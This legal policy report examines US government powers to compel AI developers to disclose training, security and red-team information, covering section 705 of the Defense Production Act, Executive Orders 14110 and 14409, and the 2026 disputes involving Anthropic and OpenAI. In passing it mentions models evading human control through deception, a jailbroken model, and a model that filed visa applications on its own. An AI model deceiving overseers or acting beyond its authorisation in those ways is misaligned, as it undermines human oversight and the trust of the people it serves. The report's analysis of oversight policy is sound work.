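The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031, and change the terms of section 705. Representative Warren Davidson and four colleagues introduced the bill in February, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none on April 15. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

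The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. Officials who unlawfully disclose confidential answers would face the same increase. Adjusted for inflation, the new maximum would be about half the 1942 fine, and still a minor expense for a frontier developer. The bill would not change the one-year prison term or let BIS impose fines without a conviction.

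A smaller edit could matter more. The bill would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion", so officials could demand only information "necessary" to the act. It would also limit industry studies to information "essential" to performing them. If a survey asked Larkfield for its full red-team report, BIS could argue under the current text that the report would help it understand the industry and that the decision was the President's. Under the new text, Larkfield could reply that a summary would be enough. Judges have sometimes read "necessary" to mean little more than useful, so the company might still lose, but it would have a better argument than it has now.

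Another part of the bill, by contrast, would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, which would strengthen the legal basis for questioning drugmakers. The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology to analyze how fields including AI affect national defense. The subcommittee's work could give BIS new questions to ask, though it would have no power of its own to compel answers.

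The bill would restrict Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it would not add that condition to section 705. BIS could still survey industries in peacetime, but it could no longer use the section to collect sensitive personal information, meaning details whose loss or disclosure could seriously harm or embarrass someone. In an AI survey, that might rule out some records about individual employees or users but have little effect on questions about chips, training runs and security.

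The House bill would also require anyone bringing a civil action against a use of the act to file directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rather than in a local trial court. The bill does not specify how this would work when the government goes to court. A company that waited for BIS to seek an enforcement order might still try to raise its objections before a local district judge, but the government would probably argue that this was the wrong court.

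## Whether that power reaches AI: the reporting requirement of 2023 to 2025

The federal government has used section 705 directly on frontier AI developers only once. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required them to report to the Commerce Department "on an ongoing basis". BIS sent a survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent quarterly system that September, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. No court decided whether section 705 allows the order, the survey or the proposed rule. The text of section 705 gives the government a good argument for asking AI developers about their capacity and security, and a weaker one for a standing duty to answer whatever BIS asks about safety.

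The order covered developers of "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and work in many contexts. To qualify, a model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards that stopped ordinary users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

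Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained, so the order also set technical thresholds that a company could check in advance. Separately, it required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

### The survey of January 2024

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start. On day 88, January 26, 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the coming survey at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). BIS later said it issued the survey that day. But Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters that the department still planned to send the requests "soon" and would give companies 30 days to answer. Raimondo said she would treat a refusal as a "red flag".

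Officials soon presented the survey as an accomplishment. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), dated January 29, lists using the DPA to "compel" reports of safety test results among the tasks that agencies had completed, although the 30 days had barely begun.

The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the notice of the proposed rule, gives the fullest official account of who received the survey. BIS wrote that it had surveyed companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, but it did not name them or say how many there were. It estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, which suggests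 that few received the survey. Anthropic and OpenAI probably did, judging by the models they were building.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the January exercise a "pilot survey" when it announced the proposed rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). BIS evidently expected some full responses, because it wrote that companies which had "already submitted complete information" would need to report only changes, but it did not report how many it received. It also does not appear to have published an assessment of the industry based on the survey. The survey shows that the government could send AI developers a compulsory questionnaire without prompting a lawsuit from them, but it provides almost no evidence about how well they answered.

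Even complete answers would have been hard to compare. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. One company might let a model attack a simulated network for an hour and another for a week, and both could truthfully report a result for "cyber". Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That reason is sensible, but it sounds more like product safety than an assessment of the defense industry, and it foreshadowed the legal dispute over the order.

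### The proposed quarterly duty

The rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 would have turned the survey into a standing reporting duty. BIS planned to add it to the regulations that govern its industrial base surveys. It would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, including the foreign branches of American companies, and to any individual located in the United States. Either of two activities would trigger a report:

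- conducting a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- acquiring, building or coming into possession of a cluster whose machines are linked at more than 300 gigabits a second and whose theoretical maximum speed for AI training exceeds 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second

A calculation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third counted as two operations. Companies had to state a cluster's speed "without sparsity", meaning without skipping multiplications by zero. Chipmakers can advertise higher figures by using that shortcut. The order set a lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. BIS left those models for a separate survey.

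The training threshold is easiest to understand through an example. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so assume they achieve 40 percent of their peak. The calculation is then:

- one chip: 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second
- the whole cluster: 100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second
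- time to reach the threshold: 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Larkfield uses these chips, so its 90-day run would pass the threshold about a third of the way through. A developer with 10,000 of the same chips would need about 289 days to reach it.

Utilization did not affect the cluster threshold, which was based on theoretical speed. The peak speed of 100,000 such chips is exactly 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, and the rule covered only clusters above that figure. One more chip would make Larkfield's cluster reportable, provided its network was fast enough. The developer with 10,000 chips would not have to report its cluster, but would have to report a run long enough to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

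When BIS published the proposal, the training threshold exceeded all or virtually all models in use. BIS was preparing mainly for the next generation, and it asked for notice before training began. Notices were due on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October. Each would cover the quarter just ended and anything planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and further deadlines would follow:

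| Event | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS sends its questions | 30 days to answer |
| BIS finds a notice or answer incomplete | 14 days to resubmit, repeated until it is complete |
| BIS asks for clarification | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| A company that has reported has no further activity | A short statement each quarter, for seven quarters |

If Larkfield had decided by October 15 to start its run the following March, it would have had to notify BIS that day. A decision made in December would have gone into the January notice. Either way, BIS could have asked about the security of the training process and received answers before the run started.

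The rule would have worked less reliably for Larkfield's red-team result. The run ended in the second quarter, so Larkfield would include it in the notice due on July 15. If BIS sent its questions on July 20, Larkfield would have to answer by August 19, and officials would learn of the grid attack before the September release. But the rule set no deadline for BIS to send questions. If its staff took until late August, the answers could arrive after the release. Larkfield did not have to wait for BIS, because the rule required reports but gave BIS no power to delay a model's release.

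BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" four topics. Three came from the order's list and covered training, model weights, and red-team results with any measures taken in response. The fourth was "other information" about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS could therefore have asked about a newly discovered danger without writing another rule. Companies, however, could not know what records they would need until the questions arrived, and they then had 30 days to respond.

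BIS estimated that the new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the rule. Across 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two weeks of one person's work every quarter. This seems low for a process that might involve lawyers, security staff and the engineers who ran the tests, though the expense would still be tiny for a company training frontier models.

### What the developers asked for

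Anthropic and OpenAI both filed comments, and neither objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report every six months instead of every quarter, and it wanted more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an analysis for LawAI, summarizes both companies' requests.

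Reporting half as often would have made little difference to what officials knew about planned training runs, since each notice already covered the next six months. It would have mattered more for test results, which companies could have reported months later.

OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI". Standard questions would have dealt with the problem of incomparable tests but made it harder for BIS to follow up on anything unexpected. The oil companies had sought a similar restriction on use, without success, when EIA shared their answers with antitrust enforcers.

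Trade associations made similar requests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) thanked BIS for its efforts and proposed semi-annual or annual reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, and wanted the reports exempt from public-records requests. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, suggested regular meetings between BIS and the Defense Department's AI office. It also cautioned that reporting could not guarantee that companies would behave responsibly.

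Bullock concluded from the developers' comments that a lawsuit was unlikely, because anyone challenging the rule would probably have to be subject to it. The prediction is reasonable, but the developers' acquiescence does not show that the rule was lawful. They had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may accept a reporting requirement it could have challenged.

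The strongest opposition came from people who would not have had to file. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, asked the Commerce Department in November 2023 for records showing its legal authority for the reporting requirement. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) replied the next day that it could not meet the 20-day statutory deadline. In January 2024 the foundation sued for the records (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach*, 2024), but it did not ask a judge to stop the reporting requirement.

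### Is an AI model part of the national defense?

The government's legal case for the rule depended on four premises:

1. Section 705 lets the President demand any information that helps to administer the DPA, including information for studies of the industrial base.
2. The act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, as well as military production.
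3. Frontier models affect the national defense in that sense.
4. The President may demand such information repeatedly, just as he may demand it once.

The statute's very broad wording supports the claim about administering the act, since it covers whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, accepts that these words give the President significant discretion, but argues that the President can use it only to carry out the DPA's own programs, which make sure that critical goods are available. On this view, the Biden administration wanted the information to help it design future AI regulation, and section 705 does not cover research for a different law.

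BIS answered, plausibly, that the reports would help it decide whether to stimulate the development of dual-use models, support particular types of model or invest in defenses against them. Section 705's industry studies are meant to inform such decisions about industrial capacity. This answer is a good justification for asking how many companies can train a frontier model, but it would be a weak one for using the "other information" topic to ask about, say, discrimination in hiring software.

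On the meaning of "national defense", Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) argued that the DPA grants emergency powers and that AI is not an emergency. The foundation may be right that Congress should reserve the act for emergencies, but section 705 does not require one. Mehra argues more narrowly that Congress confined the definition to tangible subjects such as military operations, energy and infrastructure. But as Mehra acknowledges, the act's definition of critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems, and it would be odd if the government could ask about a power grid's transformers but not about software that could shut the grid down.

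In reply to the objection about history, Bullock points out that presidents of both parties have used the DPA for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001 and blocking Chinese acquisitions of American semiconductor companies. The gas example helps to show how broadly presidents have read "national defense". The acquisitions example is less useful because Congress gave the President the power to block acquisitions in a specific 1988 amendment, which doesn't show how far section 705 extends.

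Republicans in Congress focused on whether AI models had any connection to defense. According to the U.S. House record of a hearing on the order, one of them asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" The Washington Times (2024) reported that at a hearing in March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the House panel on cybersecurity, called the use of the act "executive overreach and quite frankly illegal". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the panel that the order would let the government watch a whole industry for risks unrelated to production. Mehra adds that AI was not in short supply, and that the DPA had historically dealt with physical shortages rather than "abstract knowledge".

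In its notice, BIS gave a separate defense reason for each kind of information. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need frontier models to remain competitive, so the government had to know who was building them. BIS said the government needed safety test results because an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in a weapon, and security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the military relied on. Red-team results would show what foreign adversaries or terrorists might do with a model, which would help officials decide whether defense companies needed money to counter those uses.

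The explanation for red-team results is the most strained of these, since almost any danger might justify some spending on defense. But it is plausible for biological weapons or cyberattacks. In British tests in 2026, the Mythos model carried out a long attack on a corporate network, which made the connection to infrastructure much easier to demonstrate.

The disagreement arises partly because the order had several aims. Mehra argues that the reporting requirement had little to do with defense, quoting passages about labeling AI-generated content, bias and the displacement of workers. Those passages come from the order's general statements of purpose, and BIS did not rely on them in the proposed rule. Mehra also thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. BIS had requested something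 close to that, along with much else. The dispute is therefore about which questions BIS could ask and whether it had shown a defense reason for each.

The requirement to keep reporting was the clearest departure from BIS's earlier surveys. Bullock concedes that those had mostly been one-off. Mace complained that the new powers had "no logical sunset", and Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected to reporting that was "ongoing and indefinite".

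Here the text favors the government. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation" and require "reports", and nothing in it limits him to one report from each company. The War Production Board also collected quarterly forms under very similar wartime wording, but it needed them to distribute metal, and BIS was not distributing AI models. BIS said it needed an "ongoing assessment" because the industry was changing. That is a fair reason to repeat a survey, but not obviously a reason to repeat it every three months indefinitely.

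Even if all four premises hold, a court could apply the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said judges should hesitate before finding that Congress has given an agency a power of unusual economic and political significance, particularly when the agency's claim has little precedent. Mehra argues that AI reporting might qualify because companies would have to hire specialists and might delay their products, and because political interest in AI was high, with states considering 694 AI bills in 2024.

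This objection seems weaker than the one about the purpose of each question. Mehra does not estimate the cost. Even if BIS's figure of 5,000 hours were ten times too low, some of the richest companies in the world would together have spent only about 50,000 hours a year complying. The rule would not have stopped any of them from training or selling a model. A rule requiring BIS's permission before a training run would be far more vulnerable to the doctrine, and would also go beyond what section 705 authorizes.

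James Baker, a former federal judge, considered this use of the act in a 2021 paper, before either the order or the rule existed. Bullock quotes his view that "Section 705 is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong", and his prediction that using it on private AI research would meet "challenge and controversy". The controversy came mostly from Congress and advocacy groups. At the March hearing, Representative Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, defended Biden by arguing that Congress was "not doing anything" about AI. That may explain why Biden turned to an old statute, but Congress's inaction cannot expand the powers in that statute. Bullock thought the rule was lawful but would have preferred a new act of Congress.

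### What remained after the revocation

Bullock predicted in October 2024 that the reporting requirement would last unless the next administration chose to drop it. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation removed the instruction behind the proposed rule, which never took effect.

BIS may not have formally withdrawn the proposal. The docket listing on FR Tracker, a site that follows federal regulations, shows only one Federal Register document, the September 2024 notice, and no final rule or notice of withdrawal. The listing is not conclusive, because an agency can also abandon a proposal by dropping it from the government's regulatory agenda. Either way, developers have no duty to report under an unfinished proposal.

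The revocation left in place section 705 and the 2012 order that delegates its authority to the Commerce Department. While the DPA remains in force, BIS could send AI developers another survey without reviving Biden's order, and could defend the survey with most of the same arguments. The Trump administration instead chose a voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the Biden administration also used a training compute threshold outside the reporting rule, to identify important models when it restricted exports of model weights.

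### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A foreign developer can train a powerful model on a cluster rented from an American cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Under BIS's proposed rule, the government would have learned about the cluster but not necessarily about the customer. Executive Order 14110 dealt with this gap through a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the President regulate many foreign transactions during a declared national emergency.

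In the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023), Biden notified Congress that the order took further steps to deal with the emergency that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. He did not declare a new emergency over AI. Under IEEPA, the President can require people to keep full records of the transactions the act covers, and to report on them under oath before, during or after they take place.

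For questions about foreign customers, IEEPA is in some ways a stronger power than section 705. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year under the DPA. But officials can use IEEPA only when there is an emergency and a foreign interest in the transaction, so they could not use it to ask Larkfield about an American training run in which no foreigner had a stake.

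In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to tell the government when those customers trained the most powerful models. CSET (2024), a security and technology research center at Georgetown University, advised the department to proceed with only the identity checks for now and to refine them with the providers' input. One practical reason to start with the checks was that a report about a foreign training run would be of little use if the provider had the wrong name for the customer.

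The department had not issued a final rule by the time Biden left office. The proposed requirement to report AI training came from Biden's order, so the revocation removed its basis. The proposed identity checks were based on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, so the department could still finish that part, though it is unclear whether it intends to.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to regulate imports does not include a power to impose tariffs on them. The decision does not directly threaten a reporting rule, because the act explicitly grants the power to demand records and reports, whereas the government had to infer the tariff power from general words. A cloud company could still use the decision to argue for a narrow reading of the transactions the act covers. It might say, for example, that a foreign customer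 who rents computing time acquires no interest in property, so the rental is not a transaction the President can demand reports about.

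## Requests backed by a threat

Officials can often get confidential information from a firm without a legal order, by asking for it and making clear that refusing will have consequences. The firm has no duty to answer, but does so because it believes officials will otherwise compel disclosure or impose some other sanction.

Suppose Larkfield invites government testers to examine its model because they know more than its own staff about attacks on power grids. This cooperation is voluntary, and if Larkfield cancels the visit, it loses only their help. If BIS subpoenas the test logs under section 705, Larkfield has to produce them unless a judge upholds its objections, and the statute limits the punishment for refusing. If an official instead asks for the logs and mentions Larkfield's pending export license, Larkfield has to consider what it thinks the official might do if it refuses. That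 could be far worse than a $10,000 fine.

Officials can make such requests quickly because they don't have to write a rule, invite comments or persuade a judge. By contrast, BIS took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose its quarterly reporting rule, and never finalized it.

These requests are fast, but they have drawbacks for both parties. No statute defines a complete answer, so a firm can leave out the most useful part, and an official can keep asking for more. A firm that gives in usually has no order to challenge in court. Congress and the public may never learn what officials asked for or what they promised in return. The firm may also lose some protection, because section 705's criminal penalty for leaking confidential answers covers information that officials obtained under that section.

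### The chip request of 2021

In 2021 carmakers were idling factories because they could not get enough chips, many of them cheap, older designs. Officials had heard that some buyers were making the shortage worse by hoarding, but they lacked the data to check. On September 23, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo met chipmakers and their customers and announced a request for information. The department published it the next day and asked companies to respond by November 8.

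The request was voluntary. Raimondo told Reuters, "I don't want to have to do anything compulsory", but said she would have no choice if companies failed to comply. She had in mind using the Defense Production Act to compel them.

The department asked chipmakers what types of chip they made, how many they had produced since 2019, how long customers were waiting, and how many days of stock they held. It also asked which products had the largest backlogs, who the top three customers for each product were, and what share of its sales each customer accounted for. Buyers had to explain which chips they could not get and how the shortage was affecting their own production.

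The question about customers caused the most trouble. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes chips designed by companies that compete with one another and trust it not to reveal their orders. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, also worried about disclosing their inventories, because a buyer who knows that a supplier has a lot of unsold stock can hold out for a lower price. South Korea's trade minister raised the breadth of the request with American officials. Taiwan's government said it would support its companies if they received unreasonable demands, and TSMC's general counsel promised not to give away customers' secrets.

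All three companies answered by the deadline, but none answered everything. TSMC said its response disclosed no data about specific customers. According to South Korean press reports, Samsung and SK Hynix also left out customers' names and grouped some figures by broad product type. Raimondo did not carry out her threat. She had never said how much a company could omit before she would treat its answer as a refusal.

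A compulsory survey might have got more from TSMC, because it overrides private secrecy agreements. The company could have told its customers that the law required it to disclose their names, an excuse it lacked when the request was voluntary. The threat would still have been harder to carry out against these companies than against American ones. All three had operations in the United States, but the most valuable records were in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments would have objected.

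The department received more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer, and published its findings on January 25, 2022. The typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. Median demand was 17 percent higher than in 2019, and chip factories were running at over 90 percent of capacity. The department also identified the scarcest products, mainly older microcontrollers, analog chips and chips that handle light. It concluded that the main problem was a lack of manufacturing capacity.

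These were useful results for four months' work, but they did less to settle the argument about hoarding. A median of five days makes it unlikely that most buyers were stockpiling, but a few large hoarders would barely affect it. Finding them would have required the customer-level data that the biggest suppliers had withheld. The department said it would look into claims of unusually high prices for the scarce chips.

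### Testing agreements and the order of June 2026

The US government's access to frontier models was at first largely voluntary. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers examine their models before release, under agreements with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Many other leading developers joined in early May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. By then the White House was considering a review system that would give the government "first access" to powerful models, so the later companies may have signed partly to avoid something stricter. Ball and Frazier, writing the same week, recommended voluntary testing to companies for that reason, but warned that companies would stop cooperating if officials let sensitive details leak.

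President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns models with advanced abilities to attack or defend computers. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of those abilities and to set a threshold. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones do. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

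1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it
3. work with the government to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the partners' preview, so the public may have to wait longer than a month. Unlike Biden's order, this one contains no request for notice of training runs or for a company's own red-team results. Government testers would learn what the model can do by testing it. They could have repeated Larkfield's grid attack in August if Larkfield had offered them the model, but they would have had no warning in March that it was coming. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results as well, and noted that the scheme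 would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part.

Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. He could hardly have created one through the order anyway, because it cites no particular statute. An analysis in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system that lacked plausible statutory backing.

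The disclaimer, however, covers only section 3, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. If officials kept Larkfield's model for 60 days, or passed it to a partner that Larkfield had rejected, Larkfield would have to find another law to sue under.

### How voluntary the framework was

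On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all users. The models were offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

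The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can privately tell a single company that it now needs a license to export something. But the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and applied it to all foreigners. It also treated using a model as receiving an export. Someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights or source code, and BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on huge numbers of its answers.

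The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. The models were available again about a week later, before a court was likely to rule. The sanction had therefore done most of its damage before a judge could consider whether it was lawful, and other developers would have noticed this.

Accounts of why the department acted differ. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who later took charge of incident reporting for the White House task force, said the government discovered that a model had been jailbroken, meaning that someone had got past its safeguards. He said Anthropic refused to pull the model back and was under export controls within two hours. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, written soon after the letter, called the decision "entirely arbitrary". It said officials were responding to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, without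 formal testing or an agreed threshold for danger. Both accounts could be partly right, since officials may have had a real reason for alarm but no settled procedure for handling it. However, Michael was defending his own administration, and Transformer was unsure about Amazon's role.

OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. On June 26 it announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had requested this and that it had told the government which partners were participating. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted the partners, and 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, reported that officials approved them one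 by one. OpenAI did not say in its statement that officials had approved the partners. Still, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which implies that OpenAI thought the government could refuse.

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the request of the government, which had just taken a competitor's models off the market. None of this happened under the framework, which did not exist yet and which agencies still had more than a month to finish designing.

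Critics on both left and right concluded that the scheme was no longer voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued that the order had always been a system of involuntary preapproval in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the same case in more detail. It pointed out that a president who chooses early users in secret could give one political party a new model before an election and deny it to the other. The center conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. It mainly objected that one president had taken sole control over the release of new models without explicit authority from Congress.

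The White House's secrecy strengthened that complaint. A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest list of these refusals. The next day, officials showed the framework to representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to 高, people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

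*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempted open models and applied only to closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This exemption is strange because a developer can switch off a closed model if a test later reveals a danger, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing open models before release would give the government more useful information than testing closed ones.

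A developer that was not in the room had little to go on. If Larkfield had missed the August meeting, it could not have known what the government would do with its model during the 30 days. Because the threshold is classified, it could not have worked out for itself whether the model was covered either, though the order does let it ask. A left-right coalition called for publication, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favored the large companies that had already read the terms. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.)

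Other critics thought the scheme was too weak. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense* mocked a rule under which companies must submit their models unless "they don't feel like it". This describes the law correctly. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, called the arrangement "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Her description seems to fit the situation after June better. It also suggests that developers of less alarming models could decline with few consequences, since the pressure depends on how worried officials already are.

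The law firm Ropes & Gray identified a slower form of pressure. When most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, participation can become the accepted standard of care, and a company that stays out may have to explain why to customers or a court after something goes wrong. This pressure would arise even without a government threat.

### The threats of October and the offer of November

The administration continued to present its approach as a partnership. When it announced the accord with AI companies in late September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). By the administration's account, the government acts forcefully only in an emergency and otherwise relies on companies that want its help.

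That account became harder to maintain in October. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications, the leaders of the task force demanded immediate incident reports and warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. Yet on October 16, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published entirely voluntary guidance on the same subject. A company that read both documents could not easily tell whether it had to report a near-miss.

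In an interview the day after the task force's first formal meeting, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that he cited the action against Anthropic as proof that the government would follow through. The Information, which published the interview in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, summarized it as a vow to use such tools on companies that did not cooperate.

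This threat was broader than any the government had carried out. Michael himself said the company's offense in June was refusing to withdraw a dangerous model. Officials did not punish any developer in the 2026 episodes for withholding a test result or an incident report. Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. A developer could reasonably believe that keeping a jailbroken model on sale might lead to export controls, yet doubt that sending a report with little detail would.

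A threat is also a poor way to get a candid report, because a company that fears punishment will be careful about what it admits. The task force seems to have recognized this by mid-November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reported that the task force had urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months if companies voluntarily disclosed critical incidents. According to the article, officials worried that the existing standards for taking action were discouraging companies from sharing information. Emergent is a software vendor, and its article relied on an unnamed official, so the details are uncertain.

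If the report is right, the offer addresses part of the problem Hoefer raised, that candid reports can become evidence against the companies that write them. But the task force could only advise agencies. It could not bind a state attorney general or stop an injured person from suing. A company that reported in December would also have to trust agencies not to change their minds when the 12 months ended. Michael was still working with companies on a standard way to report.

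### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A separate dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, over terms of use rather than disclosure, shows how far the government will go when an AI company refuses it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept any restrictions.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that shuts a firm out of defense work. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as essential to national defense while calling its maker a danger to it. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the designation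 instead of the act, which spared him from having to defend a new reading of the act in court. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Michael said in October that the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

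Other developers could reasonably conclude that such threats are credible. The government did not use the Defense Production Act as it had threatened, but it did impose a serious penalty, which was still in place after seven months of litigation. A company asked for its red-team results does not know which penalty, if any, would follow a refusal, and it could remain under sanction even after winning in one court.

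## Constitutional limits on compelled disclosure

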